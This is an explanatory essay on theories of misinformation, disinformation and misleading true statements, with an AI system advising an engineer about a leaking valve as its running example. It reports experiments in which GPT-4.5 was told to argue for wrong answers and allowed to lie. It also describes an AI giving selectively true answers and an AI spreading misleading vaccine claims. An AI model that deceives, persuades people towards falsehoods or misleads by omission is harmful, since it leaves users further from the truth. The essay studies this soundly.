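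In Scarantino and Piccinini's doorbell example, the ring carries information about there being a visitor even when a child has rung and run away, because a visitor is more likely when the bell rings than when it doesn't.

Their theory still contains a small truth requirement. The ring carries the information that a visitor is *probably* at the door, and it has to be true that rings make visitors probable. A defender of the veridicality thesis could therefore say that the ring carries true information about a probability and none about an actual visitor. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that probabilistic information is what usually explains behaviour. An animal that runs from a sound usually made by predators has the same reason to run when something harmless makes the sound.

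In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, Scarantino measures information by changes in probability. He drops Dretske's requirement that a signal give a state a probability of 1, because hardly any alarm call, facial expression or animal track meets it. On his account, a signal carries information about a state whenever it changes that state's probability, given some background data. The amount is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, so it is positive if the probability rises and negative if it falls.

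Take the AI system that names the right valve 95% of the time and spreads its errors evenly. When it names the north, upper, hot valve, the probability of a leak there rises from 0.125 to 0.95, which is +2.93 bits. When it names any other valve, the probability of a leak at the north, upper, hot valve falls to about 0.007, which is −4.13 bits. Dretske's figure of about 2.57 bits is the same for every answer this system gives, right or wrong. Scarantino objects that such a figure doesn't reflect how a particular signal bears on a particular state.

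### Skyrms's test for misinformation

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used the same quantity in *Signals* (2010), a book about how senders and receivers, from bacteria to people, come to share a code. For Skyrms, the content of a signal is a list of its effects on the probabilities of all the states. Each entry in the list is

log₂ P(state | signal) − log₂ P(state)

Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville illustrate this in *Signals that make a Difference* with a warning system from the American Revolution. A sexton in Boston would hang one lantern in the church steeple if the British were coming by land, and two if by sea. If both routes were equally likely, a single lantern raised the probability of a land attack from 1/2 to 1, which is 1 bit. The amount of information in a signal is the average of its entries, weighted by each state's probability after the signal. Averaging again over all the signals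 gives mutual information.

Scarantino thinks a receiver also needs the final probabilities, which Skyrms's list of changes leaves out. An entry of 1 bit could mean that a probability has gone from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 100%. He therefore includes both the changes and the final probabilities in the content of a signal.

Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. He reserves "deception" for misinformation sent systematically that benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. B counts as misinformation when it comes from the system that is right 95% of the time, because it lowers the probability of a leak in the hot valve, which is the actual state, and raises the probability of a leak in the cold valve.

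Skyrms's test gives the wrong result for D. Suppose the system is always right about the side of the plant. "On the north side" raises the probability of the leaking valve from 1/8 to 1/4, but it does the same for the three sound valves on that side. This true and useful answer therefore counts as misinformation under the test. This happens whenever an answer rules out some valves and leaves more than one.

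Fallis and Lewis make this objection in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, using the example of a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. If you turn over the third cup and find nothing, your probabilities go from 1/3 for each cup to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Your probability for the other empty cup has gone up, but you have learned something and nobody has misled you.

They also show that the test can count each of two steps as misleading but not their combined effect. Suppose the ball is under the first of three cups. One piece of evidence moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), which makes the second cup more likely. Another moves them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which raises the third cup's probability from 1/5 to 1/4. Each step counts as misleading, but together they raise the probability of the right cup and lower the probability of both wrong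 ones.

### Scoring the whole set of probabilities

Fallis and Lewis's remedy is to score the whole set of probabilities for inaccuracy before and after the signal, and to count the signal as misleading if the score goes up. Philosophers haven't agreed on how to measure inaccuracy, but according to Fallis and Lewis, finding the empty cup reduces inaccuracy on every measure proposed so far. By the same reasoning, D isn't misleading either.

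The choice of measure matters in other cases. Under the logarithmic rule, inaccuracy depends only on the probability of the true state, so a signal misleads if and only if it lowers that probability. The Brier rule adds up the squared errors for all the states. Suppose an answer leaves the engineer with a probability of 0.2 that the leak is in the hot valve, where it actually is, and 0.8 that it is in the cold one next to it. The answer has made the engineer more accurate under the logarithmic rule, because the probability of the true state has risen from 0.125 to 0.2, but less accurate under the Brier rule, because the total squared error has risen from 0.875 to 1.28. The Brier result seems more sensible if the engineer is about to replace whichever valve seems more likely to be leaking.

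But the Brier rule sometimes penalises ruling out a false possibility. Suppose an engineer gives a probability of 1/7 to the leaking valve and 3/7 to each of two sound ones, then learns that one of those two is sound. The probabilities become 1/4 and 3/4, and the Brier score worsens from 1.10 to 1.125. If ruling out a wrong valve is always progress, as Fallis and Lewis's argument about the cups suggests, we should prefer the logarithmic rule, which always rewards it. Fallis and Lewis remain neutral between the two rules, though they note that the logarithmic one would fit the rest of Skyrms's theory.

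Their remedy has an awkward consequence for mimicry. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Suppose that a male has a 5% chance of being near a mate and a 1% chance of being near a predator, and that both kinds of female always signal. After a signal, the chances rise to about 83% and 17%. If the sender is a predator, the probability of the true state has risen from 1% to about 17%, so the signal has made the male's probabilities more accurate even though he gets eaten when he responds. Fallis and Lewis accepted that such a signal is neither misleading nor deceptive once the males' responses have adjusted to the mimics. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they instead proposed a new account of content under which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

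### How a signal can have false content

Skyrms's theory makes it hard to see how a signal could ever be false. He takes a signal's propositional content to be that the actual state is one the signal doesn't rule out. Birch points out in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that this content is always true. A signal with false content would have to occur in a state it rules out. But Skyrms's probabilities are frequencies, so if a signal ever occurs in a state, that state has a probability above zero given the signal, and the signal doesn't rule it out.

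In Birch's example, vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard alarm call when they see a cheetah. If the call means only what it correlates with, it means "leopard or cheetah", and the monkey has made no mistake. The AI system that is right 95% of the time might give any of its answers whichever valve is leaking, so no answer rules anything out. This leads to the stranger result that "North, upper, cold" has the same propositional content as the tautology F, "one of the eight".

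Birch rejects the quick fix of saying that a signal rules out any state it makes very improbable, such as one with a probability below 1%. Dretske demanded certainty because of two principles, which let people combine pieces of information and pass them along a chain, and Birch wants to keep both. He also rejects treating false signals as malfunctions, because an animal that sends a false signal to get food may be functioning properly.

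His own solution is that a signal's content is the information it *would* carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual behaviour. A separating equilibrium is a stable pattern in which each state has its own signal. If only leopards prompt the call at the equilibrium nearest to the vervets' behaviour, then the call means "leopard", and a monkey that gives it for a cheetah is wrong. Similarly, the AI system's behaviour is close to a pattern in which it names each valve only when that valve leaks, so B means that the cold valve leaks, and B is false.

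In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) reply that the nearest separating equilibrium can give the wrong meaning. Suppose a sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and in state 3 uses signal 2 49% of the time and signal 3 51% of the time. The receiver takes signal 1 to mean state 1 slightly more often than state 2. The smallest change that would give every state its own signal is to move signal 2 to state 2. On Birch's account, signal 2 would mean state 2, although the sender uses it only in state 3.

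Skyrms and Barrett propose reading a signal's meaning from situations in which sender and receiver have the same interests. "Wolf" means wolf because of how villagers use the word when they want to warn each other, and would still mean that if boys cried wolf every day. Similarly, capuchin monkeys use their usual alarm calls to frighten dominant monkeys away from bananas. In one set of experiments, the dominant monkeys nearby fled from about 40% of these false calls. Skyrms and Barrett note that in some species most alarm calls are false, so we can't find out what a call means just by counting what usually prompts it. But they don't insist that theirs is the only right account, and they agree with Birch in many cases.

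The problem is less serious for AI systems that answer in a human language, because the words get their meaning from how people use them. B would be false even if the system had produced it at random. Birch's argument still shows that we can't identify false answers just from the correlations between a system's answers and the facts. We also have to know what the answers mean.

### Accuracy from the receiver's side

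The real frequencies can also differ from what a receiver expects. *Problems for Predictive Information* discusses the scarlet kingsnake, a harmless snake whose coloured bands imitate those of the venomous coral snake. Coral snakes died out in the Sandhills of North Carolina around 1960, but predators there continued to avoid banded snakes, and over the following decades the kingsnakes evolved to resemble coral snakes even more closely. Since no banded snake in the area is now venomous, the bands *lower* the real probability that a snake is venomous. On Skyrms's account, they therefore carry no misinformation about venom, although they still fool predators.

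We could measure information using the receiver's expectations instead of the real frequencies. The paper objects that the information would then no longer be in the signal. For example, an ancient Greek sailor who thought storms showed Poseidon's anger would get information about Poseidon from a storm. This is a good objection to a theory of what signals transmit, but it has much less force against a measure of how a signal affects the receiver, because that measure has to start from what the receiver already believes.

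The accuracy change of an answer is such a measure. It is the rise or fall in the probability that the receiver gives to the true state, on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy change = log₂ q(true state | answer) − log₂ q(true state)

Here q stands for the receiver's own probabilities, so the formula is Skyrms's entry for the actual state with the receiver's beliefs in place of frequencies. In a close counterpart from machine learning, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) compares the probability a model gives the correct label when it has the input with the probability given by a version trained without the input. A negative result means that ignoring the input would have been better.

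Suppose the engineer sets aside the contradiction E, gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever the system asserts, and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other valves.

| | Answer | Probability of the leaking valve afterwards | Accuracy change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "North, upper, hot" (true) | 0.9 | +2.85 |
| B | "North, upper, cold" (false) | 0.014 | −3.13 |
| C | "South, lower, cold" (false) | 0.014 | −3.13 |
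| D | "On the north side" (true) | 0.225 | +0.85 |
| E | "North, not north, upper" (contradiction) | 0.125 | 0 |
| F | "One of the eight" (tautology) | 0.125 | 0 |

B and C have the same score because this engineer doesn't allow for near misses. An engineer who knew that the system's only fault was confusing hot and cold lines could assign all of the remaining 0.1 probability to the hot valve after hearing B. The engineer would then lose only 0.32 bits from B.

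The engineer can gain at most 3 bits from a true answer, because a probability can't exceed 1, but can lose any number of bits from a false one. If the engineer assigns the system's answer a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, A gains 2.99 bits and B loses 6.45. An engineer who is completely certain loses infinitely many bits when the answer is wrong.

### Why the losses need not add up

Despite this asymmetry, the losses cannot outweigh the gains on average if the receiver's probabilities match the real frequencies. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information*, note that a single event can misinform but that the average amount of information is never negative. An engineer who ignores an answer has an accuracy change of zero. On a logarithmic scale, the best average score comes from using the real frequency with which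 each valve leaks when the system gives that answer, so an engineer who uses those frequencies must do at least as well, on average, as one who ignores the system.

For example, suppose the system is right 90% of the time, so a trust of 0.9 is correct. The engineer gains 2.85 bits in nine cases out of ten and loses 3.13 bits in the other, for an average gain of 2.25 bits. This average equals the mutual information between the system's answers and the leaks.

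If the engineer trusts the system too much, the average can fall below zero. Kemp and Bettencourt (2022), in *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments*, derive a formula that covers this case:

average accuracy change = mutual information − mismatch

The mismatch is the average divergence between the real probabilities given each answer and the receiver's probabilities. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. (The formula assumes that the receiver's probabilities were correct before the answer arrived.)

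Suppose the system is right only half the time, with its errors spread evenly, and the engineer still assigns each of its answers a probability of 0.9. The answers carry about 0.60 bits of mutual information, because the system is right much more often than the one time in eight expected by chance. But the mismatch between the engineer's probabilities and the actual ones is 0.74 bits, so the engineer loses 0.14 bits per answer on average. To break even while assigning 0.9, the engineer would need the system to be right about 52% of the time.

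Kemp and Bettencourt's formula describes how a bettor's wealth grows. A fair bet on one of eight equally likely valves pays eight times the stake. If the engineer divides all their money among the valves in proportion to each valve's probability, a correct answer multiplies the money by 7.2 and a wrong one by about 0.11. After one correct answer and one wrong one, the engineer has about 82% of the original sum.

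Hirono and Hidaka (2015), in *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling*, explain that when an informant is sometimes wrong, the tips raise a bettor's best possible average growth rate by exactly the mutual information between the tips and the results. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) points out that a bettor who uses the tips well can lose money on any single race but never goes bust.

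One large loss is therefore poor evidence that an adviser is bad for the people who use it. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez makes a related criticism of Skyrms for judging signals one at a time. He argues that sender and receiver manage a whole channel together, and that a signal can count as deceptive on Skyrms's test even if it belongs to a code that serves both sides fairly. A smoke alarm that sometimes reacts to toast may still be the best option if a less sensitive one would miss fires. But someone who wants to know why a particular engineer shut the wrong valve still needs the figure for that one answer.

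### An adviser who is always wrong

Suppose the engineer has narrowed the leak down to the hot and cold valves on the upper level of the north side, with a probability of 1/2 each, and asks an adviser who always names the wrong one. If an adviser is right with probability p, and equally reliable about both valves, the mutual information between the answers and the facts is

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

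An adviser's answer carries 1 bit of information if the adviser is always right (p = 1). It also carries 1 bit if the adviser is always wrong (p = 0), because anyone who knows this can shut the valve the adviser didn't name and be right every time. The answer carries no information if the adviser is right half the time.

*When Worse Is Better*, a puzzle on a personal website, illustrates this with a story about a company that has to dismiss one of two employees who make yes-or-no decisions. The company keeps Bob, who is right about 5% of the time, and dismisses Alex, who is right about 80% of the time. A manager who does the opposite of whatever Bob decides will be right about 95% of the time. By the formula above, Bob's decisions carry about 0.71 bits each and Alex's about 0.28.

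But an engineer who doesn't know about the adviser's fault, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the valve the adviser names, leaves only 0.1 for the valve that is leaking. The accuracy change is log₂ (0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits, for every answer. In Kemp and Bettencourt's formula, this is 1 bit of mutual information minus 3.32 bits of mismatch. With the same level of trust, the engineer would gain 0.85 bits from each answer of a perfect adviser, and would lose an average of 0.74 bits per answer with one who is right half the time.

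None of the always-wrong adviser's answers is misinformation by Skyrms's test. When the adviser says "cold", the real probability that the hot valve leaks rises from 1/2 to 1, which is the right direction. Dretske's definition likewise implies that the answer carries the information that the hot valve leaks. Both results are reasonable accounts of what somebody could learn from the adviser, but neither shows that this engineer shuts the wrong valve every time.

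*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a measure called "usable information", which falls between mutual information and accuracy change. It is the information that a particular kind of reader can extract from a text, so encrypting the text lowers it and decrypting the text raises it again. The always-wrong adviser's answers are like text in a very simple cipher, and the engineer lacks the key. But usable information is calculated for a reader that has learned to make the best predictions it can, so average usable information is never negative. The engineer hasn't learned to do that, so their average accuracy change can be negative.

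The adviser's full bit also depends on there being only two possibilities. If there are eight valves and the adviser names one of the seven wrong ones at random, an engineer who knows this can rule out only the named valve, which provides 0.19 bits. An engineer who assigns the named valve a probability of 0.9 loses 3.13 bits every time.

Mutual information also doesn't show whether anyone has used an answer. Calcott and colleagues describe a sender that transmits the same signal along two channels, only one of which reaches the receiver. Both channels carry 1 bit about what the receiver will do, but only one affects the receiver's behavior. Similarly, if a warning lamp and an AI system rely on the same sensor, and the engineer looks only at the lamp, the system's answers will still correlate with which valve the engineer shuts.

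Kemp and Bettencourt also show that receivers can correct misplaced trust by checking what happened after each answer and updating their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Their trust then moves towards the adviser's real success rate. In the simplest version of the model, the gap eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of outcomes they have seen. An engineer who opens up each valve after shutting it would soon notice that the adviser is always wrong. Without finding out which valve was leaking, the engineer has no such reason to change the 0.9 and can go on losing 2.32 bits per answer indefinitely.

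## Can a true answer mislead?

Suppose both upper valves on the north side failed their last inspection, the hot one badly and the cold one slightly. The engineer asks which valve leaks, and the AI system replies, "The north, upper, cold valve failed its last inspection." The reply is true but leaves out the hot valve's result. The engineer concludes that the cold valve leaks and shuts the wrong one.

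Another day, the system replies, "The north, upper, hot valve has been leaking since Monday." The leak began on Tuesday, so the answer is false, but the engineer shuts the correct valve.

A misleading answer, whether true or false, leaves its receiver further from the truth on the question at issue. If the engineer wants to know which valve leaks, only the first answer is misleading. The second would be misleading if the question were how much fluid had escaped. Measuring accuracy change gives the same result. If the first answer leads the engineer to give the cold valve a probability of 0.8 and split the rest evenly among the other valves, the probability given to the leaking valve falls from 0.125 to about 0.029, a loss of 2.13 bits.

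### Saying one thing and implying another

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker means by saying it. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is trying to help with the purpose of the conversation, so they look for a reason for the remark. Grice called what a speaker conveys this way, without saying it, an implicature. The engineer assumes that the system mentioned the cold valve's inspection because it bears on the leak.

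A true sentence can have a false implicature. Søe (2018), in *Algorithmic detection of misinformation and disinformation*, repeats an example from the philosopher Jonathan Adler. A villain asks where your friend is, and you reply that he's been hanging around the Nevada diner a lot. He has, but he isn't there now, and you want the villain to look for him there.

Søe, in *A Floridian dilemma*, adds a case in which the misleading remark is passed on. The police ask a bank robber, without recognizing him, whether he knows where the robber is. He answers, "He is not far away." The officer thinks the robber means someone else and repeats the remark to a colleague. Søe calls the robber's remark true disinformation because he means to mislead, and the officer's true misinformation because the officer doesn't.

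A true answer can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Fake News!*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2023) give the example of someone who says that the well-respected journal *Lancet* published an article linking autism and vaccines. The claim is true, but the journal retracted the article in 2010, and hundreds of later studies failed to replicate the findings.

### Søe's dilemma

Floridi defines misinformation and disinformation as false content, so it is unclear how he would classify the robber's remark. Søe argues that Floridi has two options, both bad.

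He could deny that true content can be misinformation or disinformation. But most philosophers who write about lying and deception accept that people can mislead by implying something false, so he would have to reject much of that work. Or he could accept that the robber's remark is disinformation. Since the remark is true, it is also information on his definition. True disinformation would then be information and false disinformation would not, even if both misled people in the same way. In the valve example, "The north, upper, cold valve failed its last inspection" would be information and answer B, "North, upper, cold", would not, although both send the engineer to the same wrong valve.

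Søe's claim that the second option makes Floridi's account incoherent seems too strong. A detective who recognised the robber could learn something from "He is not far away", so calling it information isn't absurd. Floridi would have to stop defining misinformation and disinformation as false content, and stop using truth to separate them from information. He could still hold that all information is true, but not that information is always good because it is true, an assumption Søe attributes to defenders of the veridicality thesis.

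Floridi might try adding "non-misleading" to his definition. Søe objects that this would leave out false statements that convey a truth. If someone standing in heavy rain says "Lovely weather", the sentence is false, but it misleads nobody and everybody understands that the weather is awful. This objection isn't very strong, because Floridi's original definition excludes the sentence too, and he could say that the information lies in what the speaker implied. A bigger problem is that the same content can mislead one person and not another. Floridi wants a message to be information whether or not anyone reads it, but the new condition would make that depend on the reader.

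### Sorting by misleadingness and intention

Søe's own proposal makes no use of truth. It asks whether content is misleading and whether the source intended that.

| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading** | Disinformation | Misinformation |
| **Not misleading** | Information | No name |

Søe uses "misleading" to mean tending to cause false beliefs, so a lie that nobody believes can still be disinformation. On this account, the robber's remark is in the same category as an ordinary lie, and the ironic remark about the weather is information.

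If an AI system has no intentions, its misleading answers are misinformation, but its helpful answers fall into the unnamed category instead of counting as information. Fallis partly solves this problem, for disinformation only, by defining disinformation by its function. Content can have the function of misleading because someone designed it to mislead, or because its source systematically benefits when it does. Conspiracy theories and animals' false alarm calls can then be disinformation even if nobody intends to mislead.

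Intention is also a poor basis for classifying misleading claims if the aim is to understand their effects. Weatherall and O'Connor describe one person who blames climate change mainly on sunspots, knowing this is false, and another who believes the claim and repeats it. The claim is disinformation from the first person and misinformation from the second, but its effect on the next reader is the same. El Mawas, in *Information Hazards as Activity and Content*, adds that we can rarely be confident of what a source intended.

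### Content that produces ignorance

Søe's definition of "misleading" may also be too narrow, because people can move away from the truth without coming to believe anything false. El Mawas gives the example of scientists backed by the tobacco industry, who cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. They only had to stop smokers from concluding that cigarettes were dangerous, which they could do without convincing them that cigarettes were safe.

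The philosopher Mona Simion therefore defines disinformation in terms of ignorance instead of false belief. As El Mawas reports her definition, content is disinformation in a context if someone communicates it there and it is disposed to generate or increase ignorance in normal conditions. It can do so by depriving people of knowledge they have, blocking their access to knowledge, or leaving them further from it.

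Disinformation doesn't have to be false or intended to mislead. Simion imagines a trusted local journalist who is too easily impressed by any scientific disagreement, and who reports that scientists disagree about whether vaccines are safe. The report is true, because a few scientists do dissent. The journalist isn't trying to mislead anyone, but viewers become less willing to believe what experts tell them. Simion considers this a classic case of disinformation. Another of her cases is an AI system that learns to spread misleading claims about vaccines, although nobody designed it to.

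Simion takes information to be true and denies that disinformation is a kind of information, but she allows the same statement to be both information and disinformation. It is information if it could give somebody knowledge, and disinformation in a particular context if it tends to produce ignorance there. The cold valve's inspection result is useful to someone auditing the records but is disinformation for the engineer looking for the leak. Simion's view is close to the second option in Søe's dilemma and shows that a philosopher can accept that option and keep the veridicality thesis.

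Simion also gives a probabilistic version, in which an answer carries disinformation about a true proposition if it lowers the probability of that proposition on the receiver's evidence. This resembles a negative accuracy change, except that it depends on the evidence available to the receiver rather than on what the receiver believes.

This version is too broad. D, "On the north side", is true and helpful. It is also true that the leak is either in the north, upper, hot valve or somewhere on the south side, and D lowers the probability of that proposition from 5/8 to 1/4. So D carries disinformation about it. Simion accepts such results, and says that it would merely be inappropriate to complain about them when nobody was discussing the proposition. A measure of how much an answer misleads needs a firmer restriction, so the definition of a misleading answer mentions the matter at issue.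 The engineer is asking which valve leaks, and D helps answer that question.

### Is the receiver's inference to blame?

A defender of the veridicality thesis can reply that the answer about the cold valve contains nothing false. The engineer's conclusion is false, but the system never stated it.

El Mawas, who thinks information in the strict sense must be true, develops a similar reply. He distinguishes content from the act of communicating it, and argues that Simion conflates the two. When she says that she can "disinform" people with true content, she is using a verb, which describes an act. The robber's act of saying "He is not far away" misleads the officer, but the sentence itself is simply true.

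This works well for the robber. The officer who repeats the remark is harder to classify, because he says something true and isn't trying to mislead anyone. El Mawas's initial definitions, which he later refines, count innocently spreading *false* content as misinformation, so they don't cover this case. An AI system without intentions raises the same difficulty whenever it gives a selective answer.

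Søe considers another reply, that misleading always involves something false, such as a false implicature, so the distinction still depends on truth. She answers that when a message misleads by omission, the only false thing may be the belief the receiver forms. If we counted that belief as part of the message, any message could contain a falsehood, because someone might misunderstand it.

On the best version of the reply, then, the false belief is not part of the message. This protects the thesis, which is about what counts as information and is compatible with information being misleading. But it also means that a true answer won't necessarily bring its reader closer to the truth. A reader who is misled may still have reasoned well. An engineer who asks about a leak and hears only about the cold valve has good reason to suspect that valve.

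### A prosecutor who reports every result truthfully

A source can steer even someone who draws no false conclusion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

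The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must report the full result honestly. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does better with a test that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

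| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cleared | 0 | 40 | 40 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for the judge to convict. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

No other test gets more convictions. If this test cleared some of the guilty, the prosecutor would lose those convictions and a flag would become weaker evidence. Flagging only 29 innocent people would lose the prosecutor one conviction, while flagging 31 would lower the probability of guilt after a flag to 30/61, or about 0.49, so the judge would acquit everybody.

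The test does not increase the number of correct verdicts. The judge could have been right in 70 cases by acquitting everyone, and with the test is still right in 70, counting the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 who were cleared. Yet the test provides about 0.28 bits of information per defendant on average. For each of the 30 innocent people it flags, the judge's probability of innocence falls from 0.7 to 0.5, an accuracy change of −0.49 bits. Those 30 reports are true, but they mislead the judge even though the judge interprets each of them correctly.

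Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the judge's probabilities of guilt after the test must average the original 30%, which limits how often the prosecutor can win. Here, 60% of cases end at 0.5 and 40% end at 0, which averages 0.3. Because the judge convicts only at 0.5 or higher, convictions can't exceed 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the judge required 0.9, the maximum would be about 33%. If 45% of defendants were guilty and the judge required only 0.5, it would be 90%. The prosecutor is equally truthful in every case, so honesty alone doesn't determine the maximum, which also depends on the judge's initial belief and the probability the judge requires to convict.

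The limit also assumes that the judge understands the test. If the judge wrongly believed that the test flagged only the guilty, the prosecutor could choose one that flags everyone, truthfully report 100 positive results, and get 100 convictions. A guarantee of truthful reports doesn't by itself limit how far a source can steer people. Kamenica and Gentzkow also forbid the prosecutor to conceal results. The AI system that mentioned only the cold valve's inspection broke that rule without saying anything false.

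### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand compared the effects of flagged falsehoods and other content that discouraged vaccination in a 2024 study in *Science*. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), a press release from Allen and Rand's university, describes randomised experiments in which the researchers showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured how the headlines changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The reliable predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harmed health.

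The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links popular on Facebook between January and March 2021, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had viewed the link. The result is an estimate of changes in people's intentions, not a count of people who stayed unvaccinated.

False content had the larger effect per view. In the experiments, headlines with false claims about the vaccine lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. But Iyer (2024), in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*, notes that falsity by itself was not enough for a headline to lower intentions. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were also predicted to do more harm per view than unflagged ones.

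The totals were very different, because few people saw the flagged links. These received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious-disease research centre, the estimated totals per Facebook user were:

- **Flagged misinformation:** a fall of 0.05 percentage points in vaccination intentions.
- **Unflagged content that was sceptical of vaccines:** a fall of 2.28 points, or about 46 times as much.

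The first figure is so small because there were few views per user. Facebook had about 233 million users in the United States, so 8.7 million views is roughly one for every 27 users. If each view lowered intentions by 1.5 points, the average fall would be about 0.06 points. Unflagged sceptical content did less harm per view, so to do 46 times as much harm in total, it must have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million.

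One *Chicago Tribune* story received 54.9 million of those views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. Its headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine and that authorities were investigating why. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but MIT Sloan points out that most people on social media probably never read past the headline.

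These results only partly support *On Conceptual Disinformation* (Simion and Kelp, 2026), which argues that clever disinformation campaigns avoid false content because most people are much more vulnerable to subtly misleading content than to blunt falsehoods. On Facebook, blunt falsehoods were more persuasive to the people who saw them, but subtly misleading content had more influence overall because it reached far more people.

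CIDRAP's headline calls the unflagged posts "truthful yet misleading", but the figures don't establish either description. "Unflagged" means only that fact-checkers didn't mark a story as false, and they may never have checked it. A fall in vaccination intentions also doesn't prove that a story misled anyone, because an accurate report of a rare side effect could make some people both more hesitant and better informed. The study measured influence, but to find out how much of it was misleading, the researchers would also have had to measure whether people's beliefs about the vaccine's risks became less accurate.

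## Do false AI answers move people as much as true ones?

In most experiments with AI advisers, false answers moved people about as far as true ones when people were unsure of their own view. True answers were clearly more persuasive mainly among people who were already confident of the right answer and could argue back. These experiments can measure both how far an answer moves people and whether it leaves them further from the truth, because the researchers know the right answer and decide whether the adviser argues for it.

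### An adviser with a known record

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses before analysing any data. Participants answered 30 questions with two options each, and rated their confidence in every answer from 0% to 100%. One question asked what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. The level falls, because the rock displaces its own weight of water while in the canoe, but only its own volume once sunk. In a trial run, only 19% of people got this right.

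Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched answers.

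In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after every conversation. The fifth question was one they had been unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. It was randomly either a question the student had originally got right or one they had got wrong, so the adviser's fifth answer was true about half the time, regardless of how accurate its earlier answers had been.

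The adviser persuaded 82% of students when its fifth answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that is not statistically significant. Only about 60 students heard each kind of answer, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly 15 percentage points. True answers could still have been modestly more persuasive, but probably not much more.

Some of these students might have switched without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of that as

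(1 − c)/2

where c is the student's initial confidence. Someone who is certain would never switch by chance, and someone with no idea would switch half the time. The average here was 40%, so that is the figure to compare with 82% and 76%. It may be too high, since people often repeat an earlier guess, but the experiment had no group that simply answered again without advice.

The conversations also made students much more confident without making them more accurate. On the fifth question, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%. If we convert confidence into probabilities the way the baseline does, a student with average confidence went from about 60% to 88% sure of their answer. Given those shares of correct answers, the average accuracy change is about −0.7 bits.

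### What feedback changes

The table shows how many people the AI adviser persuaded in the fifth conversation, according to its record in the first four.

| Experiment | Feedback | Initial confidence | Fifth answer | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | True or false | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | True or false | 90% | 88% | 89% |
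| 3 | Yes | 95% | False | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | False | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | True or false | 90% | 55% | – |

In Experiment 1, students relied less on an adviser that had been wrong, but 61% still switched after seeing it fail four times in a row. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and thought its errors were about as likely to be honest mistakes as deliberate deception.

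When the researchers removed the feedback in Experiment 2, the adviser's record made no difference. An adviser that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of students, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%. Because Experiments 1 and 2 tested different students at different times, Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not.

Experiment 3 was also a harder test of persuasion. The fifth and last question was the one each student had most confidently answered correctly, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The chance baseline was only about 3%. Without feedback, an adviser that had been consistently wrong persuaded 48% of students and one that had been consistently right persuaded 38%, again not a significant difference. Because every student heard a false answer to this question, the two figures compare advisers' track records rather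 than true and false answers.

With feedback, 21% of the students whose adviser had always been wrong gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 67% of those whose adviser had always been right. Feedback protected students from an adviser that was always wrong, but it left them more exposed to a reliable adviser's first error.

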